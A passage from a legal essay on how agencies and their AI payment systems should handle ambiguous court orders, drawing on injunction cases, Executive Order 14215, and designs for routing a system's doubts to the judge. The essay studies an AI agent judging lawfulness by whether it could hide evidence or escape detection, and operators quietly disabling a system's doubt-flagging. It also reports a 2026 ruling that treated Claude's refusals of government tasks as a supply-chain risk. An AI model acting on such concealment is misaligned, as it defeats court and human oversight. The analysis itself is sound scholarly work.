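| Reconsider, under Rule 59(e) | Alter a judgment because the judge got it wrong | 28 days |
| Correct, under Rule 60(a) | Fix a clerical mistake or an omission, so that the text says what the judge meant | None, but during an appeal the judge may need the appeals court's permission |
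| Set aside, under Rule 60(b) | Release a party from a final judgment because of fraud, new evidence or changed circumstances, for example | A reasonable time, and at most a year on some grounds |

If Boasberg left the planes out of his written order by oversight, for instance, Rule 60(a) may have let him put them back in.

Parties have an incentive to mislabel their requests, since someone who has missed the deadline to challenge an order can call the challenge a request for clarification. In *Flannery Bolt Co. v. Flannery*, an appeals court rejected a request to clarify a decree whose terms were plain and covered the device in dispute. The judges wrote that the man who made the request was really seeking "a second appeal" after losing the first. The label also affects who can appeal, because a party can generally appeal at once from an order that modifies an injunction, but not from one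 that only explains it.

Filing a motion to clarify does not suspend the duty to obey. A party that wants relief in the meantime must also ask for a stay, and until it gets one, it must do what the order actually requires. An appeal doesn't suspend an injunction either. Once a party appeals, the trial judge can generally still explain and enforce the injunction, but has much less power to change it. If someone asks for a change that the judge can no longer make, Rule 62.1 lets the judge defer the request, deny it, or tell the appeals court that it has merit. In May 2025, Judge Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to tell the appeals court that a government request had merit, because the request concerned the same issue that the appeals court was going to decide.

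The government may still have to obey an order for a time after winning an appeal. On August 13, 2025, an appeals panel threw out part of the foreign-aid injunction. A week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the full appeals court told the government that the injunction still bound it because the panel's mandate had not issued. The mandate puts an appeals ruling into effect, and the court did not direct its clerk to issue it until August 28. An AI system that relied only on the panel's opinion would have stopped complying about two weeks early.

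### When a party should have asked

The leading case on failing to ask is *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about overtime pay. The employers had not appealed the original order, and they never asked the court whether their new pay schemes were allowed. Three years after the order, the government accused them of contempt. The justices held that the employers could be in civil contempt even without violating the order wilfully, and that the trial judge could make them pay the missing wages to end the contempt. The employers bore the risk of misreading the order because they had relied on their own interpretation instead of asking.

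*McComb* doesn't require a party to ask the court about every doubt. A party that acts on its own reading of an order and is right has done nothing wrong. In *Taggart*, the 2019 bankruptcy case, the justices also worried about the cost and delay of a rule that would send creditors to court for frequent advance rulings. A party with a fair ground of doubt can therefore avoid contempt without having asked, but it takes a larger risk than if it had, because a judge may later decide that the doubt was unreasonable.

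Asking the court to clarify an order can protect a party even when the judge then disagrees with that party. The appeals judge Lumbard (1986) described an example in *Town of Islip v. Eastern Air Lines*. In January 1985 the bankrupt carrier Northeastern gave up four daily flights at a small airport on Long Island, and Eastern took them over. The town wanted to limit the total number of flights because of noise, and Eastern promised it would give up flights one for one if Northeastern came back.

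Northeastern returned in June, Eastern refused to cut back, and the town sued. After a two-day trial that ended on November 5, the judge announced "permanent injunction granted" and said written findings would follow. Almost immediately, Northeastern again stopped flying. Eastern concluded it no longer had to give up any flights, since no other airline was using the slots.

On November 15, after the town had sent the judge its proposed findings, Eastern filed an affidavit that explained this reading and asked the judge to revise the ruling. The town replied three days later, saying for the first time that Northeastern's absence made no difference. In the written order, the judge told Eastern to stop two daily flights "in accordance with its agreement", which left the question open. Eastern received the order on December 5, together with a demand that it explain why it was not in contempt.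 It moved for a stay and for clarification. On December 10 the judge refused both and fined Eastern $1,000 for every flight since November 5 and $5,000 for each flight from then on. Eastern dropped the flights the next day.

The appeals court canceled the fines because both orders were ambiguous and Eastern had made reasonable efforts to clarify them. It contrasted Eastern with a company in an earlier case that had shown what courts call "studied ignorance" by deliberately not getting a copy of an order it knew was unfavorable.

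The court was fairly generous to Eastern. The airline waited ten days before raising its doubt, and it kept selling seats on the disputed flights for five weeks. But it told the judge what it was doing and why, and it stopped within a day of getting a clear answer. An agency that followed Eastern's example with the clinics would have a good defence to contempt, although some of the clinics might have closed by then.

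### The foreign-aid payments

The government's first question in the foreign-aid case got a quick answer. In a restraining order on February 13, 2025, Ali told agencies to stop their blanket suspension of aid but let them enforce the terms of individual contracts and grants. Five days later the government filed its *Status Report Regarding Temporary Restraining Order Compliance* (2025), signed by the Justice Department lawyer Indraneel Sur, which pointed out that the order "appears to be silent" on agencies' powers under statutes and regulations. The government read the order as leaving those powers alone and asked Ali to modify it if that was wrong.

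The government asked a proper question about a real gap and stated its reading openly, but it was already acting on that reading. The same report disclosed that the State Department was still holding up 6,824 grants and about 70 contracts whose terms might not expressly allow a hold.

Ali answered in a February 20 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He confirmed that agencies could use their other legal powers to end a particular award after reviewing it, without the court's "preclearance" each time, but could not use those powers to continue the blanket suspension while they looked for a new justification. He declined to hold anyone in contempt, partly because the government accepted that it had to comply promptly.

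The next day the government filed another motion to clarify, along with a request for a stay. Ali denied both within a day. At a hearing on February 25, he asked the government's lawyer whether he knew of any steps to release the money, and the lawyer said he was "not in a position to answer that". Ali then set the next-day deadline, which covered work recipients had already completed.

According to Ali's March 10 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government first said on appeal that it could not process the payments that fast. It had asked twice about its legal powers but never about the timetable, although it knew far more than Ali did about its payment systems. The appeals court dismissed the appeal because the February 25 order had not changed what the restraining order required.

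The Supreme Court's order of March 5, which SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025) reproduces, noted that the government was not contesting its duty to follow the restraining order. The dispute was about how and when. Ali ordered both sides to address feasibility that same day and held a hearing the next. He worked out a timetable as follows:

1. Both sides agreed that about 2,000 payments were outstanding at USAID, the government's foreign-aid agency, with more at the State Department.
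2. Before January 20, the agencies had been able to process several thousand payments a day.
3. After the Supreme Court lifted the stay, they had managed about 100 in one night.
4. The plaintiffs had about 1,200 unpaid invoices. Ali gave the government four days to pay them, which works out at 300 a day.
5. Nobody objected to that rate, so on March 10 he applied it to the remaining payments and offered to revisit it if the government showed a specific problem.

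By late March the government projected that it would finish by April 29. Both sides could check progress against the daily rate, which they could not do with the word "promptly." But the rate came 25 days after the original order, when many of the organizations waiting for the money were close to shutting down. If the government had reported on February 14 how many payments it could make in a day, Ali could probably have set a workable rate that week.

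### "Facilitate" and "effectuate"

A month later, the Supreme Court told another judge to clarify an order, with much worse results. Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran man living in Maryland, was on the third deportation flight of March 15, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to El Salvador. The government admitted the mistake. On April 4, Maryland judge Paula Xinis ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return by 11:59 p.m. on April 7. Chief Justice Roberts stayed the order on the day of the deadline.

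On April 10, 2025, in *Noem v. Abrego Garcia*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Judge Xinis had properly required the government to "facilitate" Abrego Garcia's release from custody in El Salvador. But her order also used the word "effectuate," and its scope was unclear. It might go beyond her authority, since a US court can't order El Salvador to do anything. The Court told her to clarify the order, with due regard for the executive's role in foreign affairs, and told the government to be ready to share what it could about the steps it had taken.

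Xinis responded that night. Her amended order dropped "effectuate" and directed the government to "take all available steps to facilitate" the return as soon as possible. She wanted a sworn account of the government's efforts by 9:30 the next morning.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Motion for Modified Schedule* (2025) asked for four more days. Its objection to the deadline had some merit, since the deadline fell half an hour into the first business day after the Supreme Court ruled. The government's next filing, the Department's *Defendants' Response to Amended Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), was harder to defend. It argued that the court "has not yet clarified" what "facilitate" or "effectuate" meant, and it provided no information. Xinis had already removed "effectuate," and the Supreme Court had approved "facilitate." The government also did not need a definition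 of "facilitate" to report where Abrego Garcia was or whether anyone had asked for his release.

The government then argued that "facilitate" meant removing "domestic obstacles" to his return, such as an entry ban. His lawyers pointed out in the *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Additional Relief* (2025), signed by Jonathan Cooper, that the Supreme Court had told the government to facilitate his release from a Salvadoran prison, and no purely domestic step could do that. They argued that the government had to at least ask for his release, and that there was no evidence anyone had.

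The appeals court agreed with their reading of "facilitate" on April 17, when Wilkinson (2025), in *Abrego Garcia v. Noem*, refused to stay Xinis's order. Wilkinson wrote that "facilitate" is "an active verb", in a passage quoted in *Judge rebukes Trump administration over Abrego Garcia case*, and that the government could not "do essentially nothing". He accepted that the executive had options for how to carry out the order.

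By then Xinis was collecting evidence instead of trying to define the word. On April 11 she had ordered daily updates, and on April 15 she let Abrego Garcia's lawyers question officials under oath, as JURIST's *Federal appeals court denies emergency stay to Trump administration in wrongful deportation* reports. The government brought him back on June 6, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, to face criminal charges.

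Ali could express compliance as a number because the government fully controlled the payments, but Xinis couldn't because the result depended partly on El Salvador. She could have listed specific acts, such as a formal request for release within 48 hours, but the government would have objected to each one on the grounds that she was conducting diplomacy. When a judge has good reason to leave a verb undefined, a party that wants to delay can always ask for another definition. Requiring the party to report what it has done is probably the better response, because the judge doesn't have to settle the definition first.

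### Clarifications that change the order

The third dispute, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, was about deporting people to countries other than their own. On April 18, 2025, Judge Brian Murphy in Boston barred the department from doing this without written notice and a "meaningful opportunity" to raise a fear of torture in the new country. He did not say how long that opportunity had to last.

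In early May, lawyers for the affected people heard reports of a planned flight to Libya and asked Murphy to intervene. He wrote that he had no doubt such removals would clearly violate his order. Two weeks later, the department gave eight men less than 24 hours' notice, all of it outside business hours, and put them on a plane bound for South Sudan.

On May 21 Murphy found that the department had violated the injunction. He ordered it to keep the men in its custody and give them the chance to object, and it did so at a US military base in Djibouti. He also clarified that in future a "meaningful opportunity" would mean at least ten days. When the government complained that his requirements had been unclear, he wrote that the government seemed to invite a "lack of clarity as a means of evasion".

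The ten-day minimum added a term to the order rather than clarifying it, since no one could have worked out the number ten from the word "meaningful", though the order may have needed such a term. This did little harm because Murphy applied the minimum only to later removals. It would have been unfair to hold the department in contempt in May for giving someone nine days in April. He based his finding of a violation on the notice the men had actually received, which was too short on any sensible reading of the order.

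On June 23 the Supreme Court stayed the April injunction in a brief order without giving reasons. Murphy now had to interpret an unclear order himself. He announced the same day that the eight men were still protected, because his May 21 ruling was a separate order. He relied on Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, in which she noted that the government had not appealed that ruling.

The next day, the government asked the Supreme Court to clarify its stay. This was the right court to ask because it had issued the unclear order. On July 3, nine days after the request, the justices replied that the stay covered the whole injunction and that Murphy could not use the May 21 ruling to enforce an injunction they had suspended. Justice Elena Kagan, who had voted against the stay, agreed that a trial judge could not compel compliance with an order the Court had stayed. Sotomayor, joined by Justice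 Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She thought the government should have gone to the lower courts first, and complained that "the administration has the Supreme Court on speed dial". The government flew the men to South Sudan within two days of the Court's reply.

Sotomayor had a point about access, since few litigants could expect an answer from the justices in nine days. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court denied a private company's motion to clarify one of its judgments. It noted that such a motion could count as a request for a writ of mandamus, an order commanding a lower court to act, but the company did not appear to have served the papers properly.

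### Judges who don't answer

Trial judges also refuse to clarify their orders, as the one in the Philadelphia dock case did, though most refusals are less extreme. A judge may think the order is already clear, the question is hypothetical, or answering would mean supervising an agency's daily work. Ali gave that last reason when he declined to order the agencies to restart aid programs within ten days.

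If the judge refuses to clarify the order, the party gains only a record of having asked. That record can help if someone later accuses the party of contempt, as it helped Eastern. It helps less if the judge refused because the order was plain, since the party can then hardly still claim to be in doubt.

An agency can also ask the court too many questions. Software that reads thousands of invoices could find hundreds of doubtful cases in a day, and no judge would answer them one by one. The agency would need to group them, so that one answer settled every case involving duplicate invoices, for example. Ali similarly said that agencies did not need "preclearance." He wanted them to apply the order honestly to individual awards and return to him if there was a dispute about the rule.

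### Letters from the Bureau of Prisons

Officials at the federal Bureau of Prisons routinely write to judges about their orders. The Bureau has to calculate each federal prisoner's release date, which can depend on whether a federal sentence runs at the same time as a state sentence or starts after it. Judges don't always specify which, sometimes because the state court had not yet imposed its sentence.

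Suppose a federal judge sentences someone to ten years without mentioning a pending state case, and a state judge then adds five years to be served at the same time. If the state has primary custody, the prisoner may serve the five years in a state prison before starting the federal ten. The prisoner can ask the Bureau of Prisons to retroactively treat the state prison as the place where the federal sentence began. If the Bureau agrees, the total can fall from fifteen years to about ten.

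Under a policy dating from 2003, when the Bureau considers such a request, it writes to the federal judge who imposed the sentence to ask whether the court objects, with copies to the federal prosecutor and the probation office. The letter typically explains the two sentences and how each answer would affect the prisoner's release, much as a good motion to clarify describes the planned act. Nobody has to file a lawsuit, and the judge can reply in a paragraph.

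But the judge's answer isn't binding, because a judge usually can't change a sentence after imposing it. The Bureau weighs the judge's stated intent or preference along with other factors, such as the nature of the crime and the prisoner's history, and makes the decision itself. Some judges don't reply, and others have to reconstruct what they meant years earlier.

The practice shows that an agency can send judges short, standard questions about their orders without halting its work. It is a weaker model when the agency is a defendant, because the Bureau usually has little to gain from either answer, whereas the health agency wants to keep its freeze. In a contested case, the other side must also see the question and have a chance to respond, because judges generally may not discuss a case privately with one party.

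Even in sentencing, the Supreme Court has been uneasy about leaving the decision with the Bureau of Prisons. In *Setser v. United States* (2012), it held that a federal judge may decide in advance whether a sentence will run at the same time as or after a state sentence that hasn't been imposed yet. One reason Justice Antonin Scalia gave was that the Bureau is part of the Justice Department, and such decisions are better not left to employees of the department that prosecuted the prisoner.

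## Whether a government AI system should ask the court or the government's lawyers

In *Setser*, Scalia worried that one side in a case would fill a gap the judge had left. An agency's AI system can create the same problem whenever it can't resolve what a term means. Suppose the clinics' payment system can't determine before Wednesday's run whether "grantees" means 30 clinics or 400. It could ask executive counsel, the lawyers in agencies, the White House or the Justice Department who advise or represent the executive branch. Or someone could build a way for the question to reach the judge.

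The executive's lawyers can answer most of the easy questions about an order themselves, and they are the right people to take the others to the court. They shouldn't make the final decision when the order's meaning is in real doubt, because they work for the party that the order binds.

### Why the question would normally go to counsel

Section 516 of title 28 of the US Code reserves litigation involving the United States or its agencies to Justice Department officers, "except as otherwise authorized by law". Under section 519, the attorney general supervises that litigation. Congress has made exceptions for some agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, but most can't go to court without the department. The Supreme Court enforces a related provision, section 518, strictly. In *United States v. Providence Journal Co.* (1988), it dismissed a contempt case because the court-appointed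 prosecutor didn't have the Solicitor General's permission to appear before the justices.

The payment system can't file anything itself. Rule 11 of the civil rules requires a signature from a lawyer, or from a party who has no lawyer, and the system is neither. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that AI agents lack legal personhood.

The system also could not email the judge. The code of conduct for federal judges generally forbids them to discuss the substance of a case with one side while the other is absent. If a judge receives such a message, the judge should tell the parties and let them respond. The clinics would have good reason to insist on this rule, because if the system asked about duplicate invoices, it would be suggesting that some of them might have cheated, and they would want to reply before the judge formed a view.

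A system with access to the agency's files might also include confidential information in its question to the court, such as a lawyer's advice, a patient's records or the position of a military aircraft. Disclosing legal advice in court can waive the agency's right to keep it secret, and a lawyer would know to remove that advice from the question.

The government's lawyers are also faster than the court. On the night of the deportation flights, a Justice Department lawyer emailed the agencies three minutes after Boasberg's oral order, whereas Ali took 59 days to answer three questions about foreign aid. A lawyer who follows several cases about the same program can also notice when obeying one order would violate another.

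Judges make mistakes too, and some of those mistakes are hard to undo. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court let the government stop paying certain teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued, partly because the government was unlikely to recover the money once it had paid. If a judge told the payment system to pay all 400 clinics tonight and an appeals court narrowed the order to 30 of them next week, the agency might never recover the other 370 payments.

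Finally, the government's lawyers answer to the attorney general, who answers to an elected president. Voters can replace a president whose lawyers read orders badly, a power they don't have over federal judges.

### What Executive Order 14215 covers

President Trump gave that last argument legal form on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the opinions of the president and the attorney general on "questions of law" controlling for all employees "in the conduct of their official duties". It also forbids employees to present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, including in litigation, unless the president or the attorney general authorizes it.

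If the attorney general issued an opinion that "grantees" means the thirty clinics that sued, that opinion would arguably settle the matter for the health agency. Many appeals courts treat the meaning of an injunction as a question of law, so an opinion on that meaning fits the ordinary sense of section 7.

The rest of the executive order supports the opposite reading. It never mentions court orders or judgments. Section 1 lists an independent judiciary among the safeguards that keep the government accountable, and section 8 requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which includes the duty to obey an injunction. The president couldn't have removed that duty anyway. In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), the Supreme Court wrote that no other department of government may lawfully revise or overturn a court's judgment, and an agency that can redefine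 a judgment's terms can effectively revise it.

Even people with a broad view of the president's power to interpret the law have usually accepted this limit. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, argued in 1986 that the Supreme Court's constitutional reasoning doesn't bind the whole country the way the Constitution does, but agreed that a decision binds the parties to the case. A few scholars, including Michael Stokes Paulsen, would let a president refuse to carry out some judgments. Executive Order 14215 doesn't claim that power.

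On the most sensible reading, section 7 governs which interpretation the government's employees put forward, but the court still decides what its order means. Even if an employee follows the attorney general's opinion, the agency may be violating the order.

Section 7 also doesn't apply to the payment system directly. The executive order's definition of "employees" comes from a civil service statute that covers officers and people the government has appointed, which excludes software and a vendor's staff. But the engineers and lawyers who write the system's instructions are employees, so an attorney general's opinion would probably affect the system through them.

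An attorney general's opinion controls only when there is one, and the attorney general won't have written one about whether a single late invoice looks like a duplicate. A memo from the health agency's own lawyer doesn't count as the attorney general's opinion. The executive order also doesn't forbid an employee from asking a judge which of two readings is right, because asking doesn't advance either reading. The attorney general can still use the ordinary power to supervise the department's lawyers to stop them from filing the question.

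### Why counsel's answer can't be final

The government's lawyers can tell a system what they think "grantees" means, but their answer doesn't settle the question. Only the issuing court can say with authority what it ordered, unless a higher court intervenes.

Counsel also have a different job. The professional rules allow a lawyer to argue for any reading that isn't frivolous. That standard suits a brief, because the other side will answer it and a judge will choose, but it's a poor standard for deciding whether to pay someone. The thirty-clinic reading of "grantees" easily meets it, and a lawyer whose client wants to keep the freeze has a strong reason to offer that reading.

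The answer would also depend on which lawyer gave it, as the split advice of March 2025 showed. An automated agency has no clerk who might doubt a lawyer's memo before it takes effect. The memo changes every payment as soon as someone enters it, and nobody outside the agency knows that there was a question.

Most of the objections to asking the court are objections to a system that contacts the judge on its own. They have much less force if counsel must file the question:

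- **Litigation authority.** Section 516 determines who speaks for the government in court. It doesn't stop a judge from ordering the agency to report something. Xinis required daily updates on Abrego Garcia, and the government's lawyers filed them. A judge could require the same lawyers to file the system's questions.
- **Private contact.** A question on the docket, with notice to the clinics, isn't private.
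- **Confidential material.** Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) lets a judge order that disclosing privileged material in the case won't waive the privilege. Counsel can also remove such material or file it under seal.
- **Delay.** Judges can be quick when the question is narrow and the deadline is obvious. Xinis rewrote her order on the night of the Supreme Court's ruling. Magistrate judges, who handle much of the federal courts' routine work, can approve search warrants by phone.

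Judicial overreach is a more serious worry. A judge who answers a series of questions can gradually enlarge an order, even if each answer looks like a small clarification. Murphy's ten-day minimum for deportation notices, however sensible, was a new term. If a judge made an error, a system that followed every answer immediately would also make thousands of payments before anyone could appeal.

Part of the solution is to make the judge's answers public and, where waiting does little harm, give the government a short time to seek a stay before an answer takes effect. Another part is Rule 65(c), which requires most plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction to provide security for the losses of a defendant whom the court has wrongly restrained, although judges often set the amount very low. Neither safeguard works well for 370 clinics with no cash, because the agency may lose the money if it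 pays them, and some of them may close if it doesn't. It's better for a judge to choose between those risks after hearing from both sides than for the agency to choose alone.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose randomly chosen panels of judges. These would suit a dispute about what a statute requires of all AI agents, and Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. They would be a poor way to settle what "grantees" means in a court order, because at least two of the three judges would be guessing what someone else meant.

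### Predicting the judge instead of asking

A system could also decide without asking anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an AI agent rely on its own view of the law, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. That ties the agent's conduct to people whose authority the legal system already accepts.

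They also see problems with prediction. Many legal rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so there is no ruling to predict. Some predictions are also accurate for reasons unrelated to whether the act is lawful. An agent shouldn't treat an act as lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or persuade the president to issue a pardon. In the clinic case, the system would have to ignore the chance that the judge never finds out about the other 370.

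Predicting how a court would rule works better for court orders than for law in general, because there is always a court that could rule. It's also less necessary, because the government can ask that court. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their idea to an "Erie guess", in which a federal court applying state law predicts what the state's highest court would say. But most states let federal courts send the question to the state's highest court instead, a procedure called certification, which the Supreme Court encouraged in *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974). Federal judges sometimes prefer to ask even though they have no stake in the answer and are experts at predicting other judges. An agency that wants a particular answer has less reason to trust its own prediction.

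Predicting the judge's answer is still useful for deciding which questions to ask. If the system is nearly certain that the judge would allow it to hold an exact duplicate of a paid invoice, it can hold the invoice and record why. It should ask the judge about less certain questions, such as what "grantees" means.

### Presidential control of an automated government

The argument for letting the government's lawyers decide is part of a larger argument about the presidency. Under unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that such control was never practical, even if the Constitution allowed it. No president can supervise nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein found the bureaucracy very hard to govern when he was a junior lawyer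 in the Justice Department.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this by acting as a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, and agencies would run their memos and recommendations through it. The model could supply a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic labels, even if the president had never thought about either. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct any drift.

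Such a model could affect how court orders are applied without anyone defying a judge. Suppose the payment system asks the agency's lawyers what "grantees" means, and the lawyers must check their draft answer against the president's predicted preferences. The president announced the freeze and has criticized the lawsuit, so the model predicts a preference for the thirty-clinic reading. The lawyers can defend that reading, and they send it back. Everyone has followed a procedure that looks reasonable, but the president's predicted preferences have determined how far a court order against the president's own policy extends.

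In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith asked why any of this was necessarily bad. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, noted that presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt had wanted to control the bureaucracy, which, unlike the president, is unelected. He asked why the result should be called a dictatorship if the AI is also "constrained by law". Executive Order 14215 similarly justifies presidential supervision on the grounds that officials with vast power should answer to the elected president.

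Rozenshtein replied that the phrase "constrained by law" was "doing a lot of work", because nobody yet knows how to build that constraint and Congress might not manage to require it. Constraining an AI by law also requires someone who can tell when it has broken the law. If the president's lawyers decide what each court order means, the law constrains the AI only as much as they allow. Anyone who defends presidential control on the assumption that the AI is constrained by law therefore has a reason to want questions about unclear orders to reach the court. The president can still choose the policy, appeal the order and ask Congress for a different law.

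Goldsmith was also very skeptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years, and he suspected that a sensible president would leave many decisions to trusted experts lower in the government. Rozenshtein conceded that a complete version might take a long time, but he thought a model for scoring asylum applications would already be easy to build and could be set to reject or accept nearly everyone. Injunctions often concern such individual decisions, so the problem could arise well before anything like full presidential control.

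Rozenshtein prefers to keep some friction in government. He suspects that professional independence and expert dissent protect the country from tyranny, and wants courts and scholars to reconsider the unitary executive theory. He is less confident about remedies. He lists law-following AI among the most ambitious, but says designers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Sending questions to the issuing court is less demanding, because the system only has to recognize that an order is unclear and refer the question to the judge.

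In a 2026 research agenda written with Rozenshtein's help, O'Keefe and colleagues raise questions about both counsel and the courts without choosing between them. They ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, or change the effect of its opinions, so that biased advice can't be used to approve harmful uses of AI. They also ask how judges can get accurate information about what the executive branch's AI is doing, and whether courts need AI tools of their own to keep up. Both sets of questions matter here. For example, a judge who receives a neatly framed question from the agency can't easily tell what the AI system left out.

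### Five ways to route a question

There are at least five workable designs for handling an unclear order, and they can be combined:

| Design | Speed | Lawful today? | Main opening for abuse | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel decides alone | Minutes or hours | Yes, subject to the order itself | Counsel picks a narrow reading and nobody outside hears of it | The agency or the Justice Department |
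| Counsel files within a set time, or the system holds | A day or two, plus the judge's time | Yes, if a judge orders it or the agency agrees | Counsel denies that there is any doubt, or asks something vague | The agency if it's only a policy, the judge if it's in an order |
| The question goes on the public docket, with notice to both sides | Minutes to post, days to answer | Needs a court order or a new law if counsel can't block it | Operators set the system to flag very few doubts | The judge, although operators can quietly starve it of questions |
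| A monitor or special master answers | Hours or days | Yes with consent, within limits without it | The appointee starts to run the agency | The judge or an appeals court |
| The order contains machine-readable terms and a contact route | Immediate for anything the terms cover | Yes | Officials treat whatever the terms omit as permitted | The judge, by amending the order |

**Counsel decides alone.** This is roughly what happens now. It works for the many questions whose answers nobody would dispute, but it fails when the agency would gain from the wrong answer.

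**File or hold.** American law already uses automatic holds in other settings. When someone files for bankruptcy, most debt collection stops, and a creditor who wants to continue has to ask the judge. For some claims against property, the hold ends after thirty days unless the judge extends it, so the judge has a deadline too. Lawyers face a similar rule when an opponent accidentally sends them privileged documents. Once notified, they can't use the documents until the privilege claim is resolved, but they can take the dispute straight to the judge under seal.

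In May 2025, the federal court in Maryland adopted a standing order for detainees who file habeas corpus petitions there. It barred the government from deporting them until 4 p.m. on the second business day after filing. The Justice Department sued the court's judges over the order, and a judge from Virginia dismissed the suit that August. The lawsuit suggests that the government would also resist an automatic hold on its software.

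The weak point of this design is what triggers the deadline. If counsel decide whether an order is unclear, they can avoid the deadline by saying it's clear. The deadline should instead start running when the system records that it is unsure what the order means, and counsel can then tell the judge why they think there is nothing to ask.

**The public docket.** Trustees have long used a similar process. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a trustee who reasonably doubts what a trust document requires can ask a court for instructions without waiting for someone to sue, and the beneficiaries can respond. The Bureau of Prisons does much the same when it writes to sentencing judges and copies the prosecutor.

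In the clinics example, the government's lawyers would file the system's question in its original wording and add their own view, and the clinics would add theirs. The original wording matters because lawyers who can rewrite the question may turn "Does the order cover all 400 clinics?" into "May the agency follow applicable law in identifying grantees?", and any judge would say yes to that.

**A monitor or special master.** Rule 53 lets a judge appoint a special master for matters the court can't handle effectively and in time. The appointment order must state when the master may speak privately with the judge or a party, which addresses the problem of private contact.

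A long lawsuit over money that the Interior Department held in trust for Native Americans shows what a special master can do with an agency's computers. In December 2001, after a security expert working for the special master, Alan Balaran, had broken into the department's systems, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the department to take any system that gave access to trust data off the internet. The department then agreed to let Balaran review its plans before it reconnected anything. This was very close to a standing arrangement for asking whether a system could be switched on. It ended badly, with the department accusing Balaran of bias and Balaran resigning in 2004.

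In the same lawsuit, *Cobell v. Norton*, an appeals court ruled in 2003 that Lamberth couldn't keep a separate monitor with broad power to investigate the department over the department's objection. In *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), the same court had cancelled a judge's appointment of the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master. Lessig was supposed to work out whether Microsoft had violated a consent decree by bundling its web browser with Windows, but the court held that deciding what the decree meant was the judge's job. So a master could probably check whether 200 held invoices fit the judge's definition of a duplicate, but the judge would have to decide what "grantees" means.

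Payroll software already carries out child support orders using machine-readable terms. The parent's employer receives a standard federal form, which states can send electronically, that gives the amount to deduct from each paycheck, the start date, the payment address and a contact for questions. The form works because the obligation consists mostly of names, dates and sums.

Protection orders are a harder case. The FBI's national crime database records their terms, such as a ban on possessing firearms, as numbered codes, and one code points to a free-text field for terms the others don't cover. A police force that finds a match has to confirm it with the agency that entered the record, which must respond within ten minutes for urgent requests and an hour for others. Courts could adopt similar deadlines. But the agency that responds is usually another police force, which can confirm that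 the order exists but may not be able to explain an odd phrase in it.

In the clinic case, fields for the covered clinics, the payment date and the treatment of duplicates would have removed all three original doubts. They wouldn't help with a problem the judge didn't foresee, such as a clinic that has merged with another.

The best design combines the last part of the table with the second and third rows. The judge states as much as possible in fixed terms and gives counsel a short deadline to file anything that remains. The clinic order could include this paragraph:

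> Appendix A lists the clinics covered by this order. If Defendants' payment system records a doubt about this order that could affect a payment, Defendants shall file the system's question within 24 hours, in its original wording with only privileged material removed. Defendants may add their own reading. Plaintiffs may respond within 24 hours. Defendants shall notify the court within one day if anyone disables this function or changes how the system identifies doubts.

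Under this paragraph, the Justice Department still conducts the litigation, both sides see the question, and the judge answers it. The agency controls the software and can still disable the function, but under the paragraph's last sentence, doing so secretly would violate the order. A judge would also have to write the paragraph before knowing what would go wrong, and a judge working late on a Friday may not have time.

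### When a vendor's safeguard counts as a security risk

A September 2026 ruling makes it risky for a vendor, without a judge's order, to build a way to contact the court into every system it sells to the government.

The dispute began when the Defense Department wanted broader use of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The department insisted on an "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then excluded Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement law, and that an appeals court declined in April to block the decision while the case continued.

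On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use.

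Anthropic argued that Congress was targeting hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade group, the majority held that the law requires no bad motive and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive sabotage and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits the department considered unreasonable.

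A system designed to ask the court about unclear orders looks vulnerable under the majority's reading. Suppose Homeland Security tells its system to authorize a handover of detainees, but the vendor has designed it to stop and ask the court whenever an injunction is unclear. On that reading, the system has denied a function that an official requested, and the vendor's good reason is no defence. Disclosing the feature in advance might not help either, since Anthropic's restrictions were not secret.

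The ruling has limits, however. An agency head must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. That finding would be hard to justify for payments to rural clinics but easier for deportation flights or military operations, where a few hours' delay in reaching a judge can matter most.

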